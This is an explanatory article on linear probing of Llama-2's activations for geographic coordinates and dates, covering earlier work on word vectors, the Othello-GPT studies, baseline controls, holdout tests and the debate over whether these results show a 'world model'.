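# Linear Representations of Space, Time and Truth in Llama-2

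## Probes, word vectors and game boards: what was known before October 2023

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In October 2023, two papers co-written by Max Tegmark of MIT addressed this question for Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported that a linear function of Llama-2's activations predicts where a place is and when a person lived or a work appeared. Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark reported a similar result for whether a simple statement is true.

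The results added to a debate that was already some years old. Some researchers hold that a model trained only on text learns a mass of correlations between words and nothing more coherent. Others think it also builds a world model, an internal model of what the text describes, though they disagree on how much structure counts as one. A successful prediction from activations seems to be evidence for a world model, but its strength depends on what else could explain the success. Earlier work on word vectors and board games had partly answered that question.

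Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone could download these parameters, so researchers outside Meta could record and alter every activation, which they could not do with closed models.

### From a place name to a vector

Llama-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Few names fit in a single token. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran about 77,000 names of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, another open family of models, and found that 97% of them span more than one token, with a median of three.

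The model looks up a starting vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Lightly adapted from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ is

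$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h^{l}(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. The running total $x_t$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and that is the prediction of what comes next.

Before the first layer, the vector at the last token of "Caspian Sea" holds only what the model stores for that token, so it doesn't distinguish the Caspian from the Baltic. Attention has to add information from the earlier tokens before any vector can represent the lake. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, at every layer.

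### Fitting a linear probe

A probe is a small model that researchers fit, after the fact, from activations to a label they already know. The language model itself stays fixed. For $n$ place names, stack the activations from one layer into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and one column per number in the vector, and put the true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and two columns. A linear probe is a matrix of weights $W$ such that $AW$ comes close to $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted theirs by ridge regression:

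$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

The term $\|Y - AW\|^2$ is the ordinary squared error. The other term penalises large weights. It is included because a probe on the largest Llama-2 has 8,192 weights for latitude alone, enough to fit coincidences in the training names as easily as general patterns. The penalty shrinks the weights most along directions in which the activations hardly vary, since fitting noise there takes the largest weights. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives ordinary least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows all the weights shrink toward zero. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the probe on part of the training data and keeping the value that best predicts the rest.

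The score that counts comes from names the probe has never seen. The usual measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on order. If a probe places every city on the correct side of the mean longitude but at half its true distance from the mean, the cities are still in the right order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, while R² is 0.75.

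A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on unseen items. The linear representation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that the model itself encodes a feature as a direction in activation space, so that projecting an activation onto that direction gives the feature's presence or strength. A property can be linearly decodable even if the model doesn't encode it as a feature, because a probe with thousands of weights can construct it from other features that the model encodes separately. Nanda and colleagues trace the hypothesis to 2013 work on word vectors by Tomas Mikolov and others, and in September 2023 they still called it controversial and "without conclusive empirical justification".

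Whether the hypothesis holds matters in practice. The residual stream is the sum of everything that earlier heads and layers have written to it, so any linear function of it splits into one contribution per component. If latitude is a direction, a researcher can identify which attention heads or MLPs wrote it, and can change the feature by adding a vector to the stream.

### Maps in word statistics

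People who write about Memphis are more likely to mention Nashville than Chicago. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) asked how much geographical information such patterns contain. They applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s and compared the results for 50 large US cities. This technique counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph, then compresses each word's row of counts to a vector of 300 numbers. For the New York Times, the table of counts covered 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close together.

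The resulting layouts correlated with the real map at r = 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Twenty-eight students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, and their averaged map reached 0.56 on the same measure, although they did far better than the newspapers on longitude and latitude taken separately (0.81 and 0.83). News stories open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have seemed similar partly because they share a state name. To address this, a second analysis used raw counts of how often city names occur within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text, and still found r = 0.32. These correlations are modest, but the procedure used no coordinates. It therefore cannot distinguish north from south, since a mirrored map fits the similarities equally well.

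*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used static word embeddings from Word2Vec, which learns one vector per word from which words occur together and keeps it the same in every context. The study fitted a logistic regression, in effect a supervised probe, from the vectors of 260 countries and 1,645 cities to facts in Freebase, a public database, and tested it on places left out of the fitting. Distances computed from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. The raw similarity of the vectors correlated with true distances at only 0.45 and 0.36 (in absolute value), so most of the gain for cities came from letting the regression pick out the relevant part of each vector.

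The regression in that study placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, presumably because people write about all of them as beautiful islands. It predicted telephone calling codes well because the codes follow world regions, which the vectors encode. A property can therefore be decodable purely because it correlates with another one. For the numeric ISO country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order rather than by region, the regression did worse than guessing the average.

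Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, turned the exercise into a benchmark. They fitted a penalised linear map from word vectors to points on the globe using 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. With 300 numbers per city and only 124 cities to fit, infinitely many unpenalised maps would have matched the training data exactly, so the result depended on the penalty. They measured error in kilometres and gave no correlations. The best vectors, from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia, gave an average error of 1,437 km, compared with 10,007 km for random placement. Many of the largest errors occurred because a city shared its name with someone or something more famous. The Japanese city Kobe, for example, has the same vector as the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

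A language model that processes context might resolve such cases and represent geography more accurately. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested this on 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, comparing BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with Word2Vec. The researchers placed each name in short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers. They scored each probe by the proportion by which it reduced error compared with the same probe fitted to shuffled coordinates. On cities, a linear probe scored 0.555 with the large version of BERT, 0.498 with Word2Vec and 0.364 with GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec scored highest, at 0.666. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, small enough to identify the continent. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models had learned limited geography and did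 not significantly outperform Word2Vec overall, but found that larger versions of the same model generally did better.

Gurnee and Tegmark took up that last observation. The biggest model in the 2021 comparison had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as the largest Llama-2, so there was reason to try again. They describe the earlier work on word vectors as covering a few hundred well-known cities and finding fairly weak correlations. That description fits Louwerse and Zwaan but hardly fits a result from 1,645 cities with a correlation of 0.88. Static vectors had performed better than a reader of the Llama-2 paper would have gathered, and Barenholtz later tested them on that paper's own datasets.

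### A board inside a game model

None of this settles whether a model trained on sequences can learn more than which items tend to occur together. Natural language makes that hard to test because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a text, whereas the full state of a board game can be recorded. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, one token per move, without the board or the rules.

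On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this. Li and colleagues retrained the model without any games that opened on one of the four possible first squares, which removed a quarter of all games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. But a nonlinear probe might itself be computing the board from a record of the moves, so they also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. It got about a quarter of the squares wrong.

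Othello-GPT became famous for an intervention experiment, in which Li and colleagues changed the model's activations while it was computing and then measured its output. They adjusted an activation by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, let the model compute the next layer, and repeated the adjustment at each layer through to the last. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that are legal on the altered board. This happened even with boards that no sequence of legal play can produce, for which the model could not have memorised continuations.

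That left a puzzle about the form of the encoding, which Nanda and colleagues solved by changing the probe labels from a disc's color to whether it belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for black, white and empty on the same network. Players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. The network had encoded the board linearly all along, and linear probes had given discouraging results for a year because they used the wrong labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks something.

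The probe's directions simplified the intervention to a single vector addition, $x' = x + \alpha p$, where $p$ is the direction for the desired state of a square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues added this vector at each layer in 1,000 test positions and counted the errors in the predicted moves, which were either legal moves on the altered board that the model missed or illegal moves that it predicted. The average was 2.72 errors per position without intervention and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 of the older gradient method. Interventions that erased a disc averaged 0.02 errors.

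Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. In the network's first layer, attention heads copy the record of which squares have been played, and the accuracy of a probe for empty squares rises from 76.8% just before those heads to 98.9% just after. From about the middle of the game onward, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, which is odd if the model works out its moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty, the network uses shortcuts in addition to the board. Editing the board in late positions still changed the moves as predicted (0.11 errors), so the model still uses the board at that stage.

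Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later repeated the probing with seven language models, including Llama-2, each trained on Othello moves, and again recovered the board layout. By late 2023, Othello had become the standard for comparison, and Gurnee and Tegmark cite the game models as the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model. Three results together made the evidence strong. The probe works on unseen games, it fails on an untrained network, and it yields edits whose effects are known in advance, since flipping a disc changes the legal moves in one exact way. The last result is the hardest to reproduce for a map of the world, because no rules determine what a language model should write if Paris moved 500 km to the east.

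### What a good probe score leaves open

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed that every probe also be tested on a control task with random labels. A probe that does well on random labels is learning from its own training data, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the underlying model. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control. Liétard and colleagues built their controls by shuffling the true answers ten times and refitting the probe. When they trained a probe to predict whether two countries share a border, Word2Vec vectors gave 85% accuracy on the real task and 49% on the shuffled one, a selectivity of 0.36. Shuffled labels should give about 50% because the test pairs were new to the probe, so the control serves mostly as a baseline here.

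Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point in the paragraph that introduces their method, citing a 2020 paper by Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy on whether probing accuracy entails task relevance. Because layers add to the residual stream, information carried by the input tokens tends to stay there, where a probe can detect it even if no later component uses it.

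A linear probe can recover information from Othello-GPT even before the network has learned to use it. Li and colleagues report, only as a baseline, that a linear probe on the untrained network predicts the state of a square with 26.7% error, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". (Nanda and colleagues report 37% accuracy or less for their own untrained baseline, but that is worse than constant guessing and may reflect how the probe was fitted more than what the network contains.) The probe beats constant guessing because even random attention passes along some record of which squares the moves named. Yet 93.29% of the untrained network's top moves are illegal. The fully trained network almost never makes an illegal move, but a linear probe with the same black-and-white labels still has 20.4% error on it. The probe's error alone would therefore suggest only a small difference between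 the two networks.

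## A map and a timeline read from Llama-2's activations

To test Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark needed many more names with known coordinates or dates than the studies of word vectors had used. They built six datasets with 186,669 entries in total. Three contain places around the world, in the United States and in New York City. The other three contain historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

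### Where the names came from

The world dataset comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and covers towns and other populated places, natural features, and structures such as buildings. It includes only the 39,585 places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 page views from 2018 to 2020, on the assumption that a language model is unlikely to have learned about places few people look up. Because the articles come from English Wikipedia, the dataset leans toward English-speaking countries. It also contains many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, so a probe could do well on stations by placing them all in the UK.

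The US dataset (29,997 names) adds cities, counties, zip codes and colleges in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. Many American places share a name (31 counties are called Washington), so Gurnee and Tegmark dropped duplicates unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. The New York dataset (19,838 names) comes from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark removed the list's many buoys.

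The dataset of historical figures contains 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark took up to 350 people per decade, ranked by their index number in the database Wikidata, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of fame. Many decades have fewer than 350, since a full set would total 105,000. The art dataset contains 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with the same page-view filter as the world places. The last dataset contains 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. To keep mostly stories about datable events, Gurnee and Tegmark used only headlines from five news desks and the first ten pages of the print edition, and left out those with question marks.

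About a quarter of the world names came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The probe reads the last token, which would often have been part of a state's name. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to move the state away from the last token. Attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to that token, so the input partly gives the location of these places.

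When they split the names into training and test sets, they also kept together all New York locations in one complex, such as a university, and all works by one creator. Otherwise, a probe could date a Queen song in the test set using the Queen songs it was trained on.

### Accuracy by layer and model size

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the three sizes of Llama-2 and fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer. On all six datasets, R² on unseen names rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. Modell found the same pattern in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) after refitting the probes for US places and for art in the 7B model. The pattern also agrees with earlier research on factual recall, which found that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, typically at the last token of its name.

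The table gives R² at 60% of the model's depth. The last column comes from a later check. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the same coordinates and dates from the spelling of the names, without a language model.

| Dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Spelling only (Garg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
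| Historical figures (death year) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Art and entertainment (release date) | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30% of the typical spread of the coordinates (the square root of 0.089). The plotted predictions form a recognisable map of the continents, but individual cities can be far from their true positions. In New York, the typical error of the 70B probe is 80% of the spread, little better than placing everything at the centre of the city.

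Larger models did better on every dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the poor result for New York because most of its entries are obscure, but they noted that the 70B model did much better there than the smaller ones. They thought this suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

The version of the paper published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also includes probes on Pythia models, which scored far lower than those on Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that this was because Pythia was trained on less text, about 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. The two model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training text.

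### How much the spelling gives away

A place's name often contains clues to its location. Polish and Vietnamese villages rarely share letter patterns, and "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. To measure this, Garg counted every run of two to four characters in each name and trained three kinds of regression to predict the target from these counts, keeping the original split between training and test names. Garg calls the best regression's score a floor, meaning the score achievable from the names without a language model. Garg also refitted the original probe for New York in the 7B model and got 0.218, against the published 0.219, so the two sets of scores should be comparable.

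The floor for world places is 0.61. (Static word vectors score about the same on these names, between 0.50 and 0.59 in Barenholtz's tests.) Garg then computes how much of the remaining variance the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For the 70B model, this share is 0.77 for world places, 0.75 for US places and 0.86 for art. It is lower for historical figures (0.58) and headlines (0.54), and for headlines in the 7B model it is only 0.21. Art has a low floor, perhaps because no creator appears in both the training and test sets, so spelling habits learned from one artist's titles don't help with another's. These shares are approximate. A better method of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower all the shares. But if some names are ambiguous, no probe could reach an R² of 1, and a lower maximum would raise the shares.

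In New York, the floor is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B score falls inside that interval and the 7B score below it. Many of the city's entries contain a borough name or a number, and the larger model may simply pass more of that information to the last token, so the result doesn't support the suggestion that large models are starting to map individual cities. For the world and the United States, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score, but the activations account for most of what spelling leaves unexplained.

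### Nonlinear probes and changed prompts

If Llama-2 encoded location in a form that linear probes can't read, as Othello-GPT does with black and white discs, a more flexible probe should score much higher. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, which have about a million weights even for the 7B model. The network did better than the linear probe in nine of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, never by more than 0.020, and worse in the other nine. For headlines in the 7B model, it scored 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe.

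Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The weaker wording is safer. In principle the network can closely approximate the linear probe, so its 0.097 lower score means that it overfitted, and a better-trained network might have recovered more. More importantly, the comparison tests only how the probe reads the activations, and it would give the same result if the model stored country labels that a linear probe can convert into coordinates.

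Nonlinear probes are still useful for measuring how much information the activations contain in any form, linear or not. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for that reason. It still reads the last token at each layer, but trains a small neural network to recover coordinates from models tuned on geographic data.

In most of these experiments, the model received only the start-of-text marker and the name. Retrieving a place's location could help the model predict the text after the name, even without a question about the place. But a prompt before the name could still affect what the model retrieves, so Gurnee and Tegmark tried questions such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" followed by the place. For the US and New York datasets, they also added where the place is, since a name like "City Hall" fits many cities. Neither addition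 made much difference in the 70B model.

Putting ten random tokens before the name also lowered accuracy, by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing names in capitals lowered it less. They had expected some loss, because capitals split a name into unusual tokens that the early layers must first recombine. For headlines, adding a period and probing at that token instead of at the last word raised accuracy noticeably. They suggest that the model stores a summary of the sentence at the period. Accuracy therefore depends on the text around the name and on which token the probe reads, even though asking the model for the location doesn't improve it.

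In *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024) applied the same method to the human body. They gave Llama-2 the names of 117 anatomical landmarks and fitted probes to predict each landmark's coordinates in a standard atlas. Again, linear probes did about as well as nonlinear ones, and prompts did not clearly help, though accuracy levelled off earlier, at about 20% of the model's depth. The average error on unseen landmarks was 8.3 units for the 7B model and 6.9 for the largest, compared with 20.7 for guessing the position of the landmark with the most similar name. The 70:30 split left only about 35 landmarks for testing, and individual errors varied by around 6 units, so the difference between model sizes could be chance. The improvement over name similarity is much larger and therefore less likely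 to be chance.

### Coordinates or country labels?

These results could arise even if Llama-2 doesn't store coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main alternative themselves. A model trained on a lot of text about France probably has a feature for "is in France", and similar features for other countries. A probe could weight each feature by its country's latitude and add them up. The result would look like a map, but the model would represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

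A case with three countries shows how this works. Suppose all places in country A lie at latitude 10, all those in B at 40 and all those in C at 60. The model adds a vector $e_A$ of length 1 to the activation of every place in A, and $e_B$ and $e_C$ to those in B and C. These three vectors are at right angles to each other, and nothing else in the activations bears on latitude. Now take the probe

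$$w = 10\,e_A + 40\,e_B + 60\,e_C$$

The dot product of two different label vectors is zero, so $w \cdot e_A = 10$, $w \cdot e_B = 40$ and $w \cdot e_C = 60$. The probe has an R² of 1 both on its training data and on new places in the three countries. All the scores above come from tests on unseen names, which can't reveal this problem.

Fitting the probe without country C can. Let the prediction be $w \cdot x + b$, with a constant $b$, and make the ridge penalty so small that it only selects the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. With places from A and B alone, the solution is

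$$w = -15\,e_A + 15\,e_B, \qquad b = 25$$

This gives the correct latitudes, 10 for A and 40 for B. But $e_C$ never appeared in training and has no weight, so every place in C gets a prediction of 25, halfway between the other two countries, instead of the true latitude of 60.

The probe does better if the model also stores latitude itself. Suppose each activation has an additional component along a fourth direction $u$, equal to latitude divided by 30. The smallest weights that fit A and B are now $w = 10(-e_A + e_B + u)$, with $b = 16.7$, and the prediction for C is 36.7. This is on the correct side of 25 but still far too low, because the probe has spread its weight over the country labels and the latitude direction. The data from A and B don't show whether the labels or the latitude direction will work for C.

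However, C can land on the correct side even if the model stores no latitudes. Suppose B and C share a second label, $g$, for "northern". The solution is then $w = 10(-e_A + e_B + g)$ with $b = 20$, and the prediction for C is 30.

| What the activations contain | Predicted latitude of C (true value 60) |
|---|---|
| Country labels only | 25 |
| Country labels and a shared "northern" label | 30 |
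| Country labels and latitude | 36.7 |

Complete failure on held-out countries would be evidence that the model stores separate country labels. Partial success rules out the simplest version of that hypothesis but doesn't establish that the model stores coordinates.

### Holding out countries and centuries

For this test, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one block of data at a time from the probe's training set, then tested the probe on that block. The blocks were countries for the world dataset, states for the US, boroughs for New York, and centuries, decades and years for the three time datasets.

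To score it, they used a measure they call proximity error. Kilometres would be misleading here, since an error of 500 km matters much more on the US East Coast, where places are close together, than in Siberia. For a place $i$ with true position $y_i$ and predicted position $\hat y_i$, proximity error is the fraction of all predictions that fall closer to $y_i$ than its own prediction does:

$$\text{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d(\hat y_j, y_i) < d(\hat y_i, y_i)\,\big]$$

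Here $d$ is distance, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The best score is 0, and a prediction picked at random from the others scores 0.5 on average. For historical figures and works, distance is the difference in time.

The table gives the average error for the 70B model. "Included" means the probe was trained on other examples from the same block or of the same type. The last two columns are from a separate test, which held out a type of entity rather than a block.

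| Dataset | Block included | Block held out | Type included | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

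When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error on its places rises from 0.071 to 0.164 but stays well below 0.5. The New York probes nearly fail on a borough left out of training, which fits Garg's finding that spelling alone can account for their scores.

Chance, an average proximity error of 0.5, is a lenient standard for this test, though. The probe with only country labels places a missing country at a central point, and always predicting a central point can give an error below 0.5. If places are spread evenly along a line and the probe locates all the others correctly, always predicting the midpoint gives an average error of 0.375. The world and US probes do well even by that stricter standard, so they must be using something that missing countries and states have in common with the rest.

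Gurnee and Tegmark then plotted where the probe put each missing country. It generally placed them in the correct direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance, much as country C came out too far south in the example. They interpret this to mean that the model has its own coordinate system, in which countries have the right relative positions, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They call the result only "weak evidence" that the probes extract features the model has learned. They note that the model might instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow national borders, such as membership in a larger region. The shared "northern" label in the example is such a feature, and it also puts the missing country in the right direction but not far enough.

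Model size made little difference to this test between 7B and 70B. The error on held-out countries was 0.170 for the 7B model, 0.156 for 13B and 0.164 for 70B, and the error on held-out states stayed between 0.188 and 0.192. When training included all states, the error on US places fell from 0.144 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest. The largest model's advantage on US places thus depends on the probe having seen other places in the same state. Richer information about each state explains this more easily than a better map of the whole country.

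The results for time are stronger. Removing a century from the probe's training data raised the error on historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, and removing a decade or a year had small effects on art and headlines. If the model stored one independent label per century, the probe would put everyone from a missing century at about the same date, and the error would rise sharply. Time probably differs from space here because language, government and place names often change at a border, while little changes at the turn of a century. People who died in 1699 and 1701 appear in similar texts, so a probe trained on the centuries before and after can fill the gap. It could do this using a stored date or many overlapping clues about period, such as titles, occupations and styles of name.

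### Cities, lakes and principal components

The probe could also be combining separate encodings for different kinds of place. A model might store the latitudes of cities along one direction and the latitudes of lakes along another, and a probe trained on both would add the two. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of entity, except any type that made up most of a dataset. In the 70B model, the error on held-out types of world place rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it didn't change. They conclude that the model represents different kinds of entity in a largely unified way.

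Art was the main exception, with an increase from 0.159 to 0.271, though headlines also got noticeably worse, from 0.144 to 0.219. The predictions for a held-out type were still in roughly the right order, as measured by Spearman correlation, so Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the problem to a constant offset. If books in the dataset are older on average than songs, for example, a probe trained without books can rank them correctly and still date them all too late.

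Success on this test does not rule out a probe that relies on country labels. A French lake and a French city would share the label for France, so such a probe would transfer easily from one to the other. The two holdouts address different objections, and only the holdout by country concerns the geometry.

In a further check, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the probe's thousands of weights to limit how much it could memorise. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most, kept only the first $k$, and fitted the probe to each activation's position along those directions. A probe on 20 components has 20 weights per coordinate, so it can memorise little about individual countries.

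As the first few components were added, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². A handful of the largest components was enough to put places in roughly the right order from west to east or south to north, but accurate coordinates required many more. Gurnee and Tegmark see this as further evidence for their interpretation of the block holdouts, that the model represents the relative positions of places and the probe learns to convert them to degrees. They add that more than two or three components were needed because the first few mostly separated types of entity.

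This argues against completely independent country labels. If the labels were at right angles to each other and covered similar numbers of places, the variation would be spread over almost as many directions as there are countries, and a dozen components could not put all the countries in order. But broad regional features, such as differences between East Asia and Latin America, affect thousands of names and could account for several of the largest components. Those components would order the world roughly from west to east without encoding longitude itself.

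### States and decades inside the 7B model

Modell approached the problem from the other side, by asking which functions of location are easiest to read from the activations. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as latitude. Modell's method chooses the target $f$ together with the weights, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

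where $x_i$ is the activation for a name and $z_i$ its true location or date. The term $J(f)$ penalises functions that bend sharply. A constant $f$ would be trivially easy to predict, so the method requires $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. After finding the best function, it looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no further function is predictable on unseen names.

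Modell applied this method to layer 16 of Llama-2 7B, using 29,503 works and 17,381 US places from the original datasets. For works, the most predictable function of the release date was nearly the date itself, which supports the choice of target in the original probes. For US places, the most predictable function could be predicted more accurately than latitude or longitude. After Modell rotated the leading 32 functions to make each as localised as possible, many of them picked out individual states. The same procedure on five functions of time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, although the R² for predicting each function was only between 0.34 and 0.44.

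So features like those the rival explanation requires, such as "is in Texas", can be read from the model, at least approximately. A flat map could not provide them. If the activations held only latitude and longitude, every linear function of them would be a tilted plane over the country, highest at one edge, and no such plane can be high over Colorado and low everywhere around it. The activations must therefore contain more than two coordinates, either because the model has labels for states or because it encodes location on a surface that curves through many dimensions. Modell favours the second description, but a probe could recover both latitude and state membership in either case.

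Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated something similar at the end of their paper, where they suggest that the model may represent position on a "discretized hierarchical mesh", a set of reference points at several scales, with each place encoded as a combination of the nearest ones. A place in western Kansas might combine features for Kansas, Colorado and the Great Plains. If so, country and state labels are part of how the model encodes position, and the distinction between labels and coordinates is less sharp than the three-country example suggests. Researchers would still need to show that the model itself combines these features into a position, as the probe does. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of this in individual "space neurons" and "time neurons", but they present the mesh as a conjecture.

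## The dispute over the words "world model"

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their probe results supported the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". When Tegmark announced the result on X, he said it showed that these models are not mere "stochastic parrots".

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They use it for a system that strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Finding a map in a model's activations does not by itself refute this description. Studies of word vectors had already recovered rough geography from word co-occurrence alone, so a system that tracked only such patterns could also do fairly well on a probing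 test. To refute the parrot description, a result would have to show more geography than word patterns contain, or show that the model uses the encoded positions as locations, for example to work out which of two cities is closer to a third.

### Marcus and Davis's objections

Within days, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published a reply that quoted an email from Ernest Davis, his co-author on the 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. Marcus had little doubt about the measurements but objected to the inference from them, mainly arguing that activations can correlate with location without representing it. He compared the claim to a sarcastic post in which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati credited Google Search with a model of physics because the number of web hits correlates with physical facts.

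Probes do show only correlation, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. But correlation is a normal place to start. Neuroscientists discovered "place cells" in rats by recording which cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot. To establish representation, researchers also need evidence that a later part of the system uses the signal, which a probe can't provide.

Marcus also argued that the finding was old, citing the studies of newspaper text from 2009 and of word vectors from 2017. He was right that a geographic signal had been found before. He went too far in adding that language models might not do any better than the older techniques, since Llama-2 scored far higher than Barenholtz's static word vectors on the same world places. Still, the older work weakens the contrast drawn in the paper's abstract, because if statistics of word use already contain a rough map, finding a map in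 a model doesn't show that the model has gone beyond statistics.

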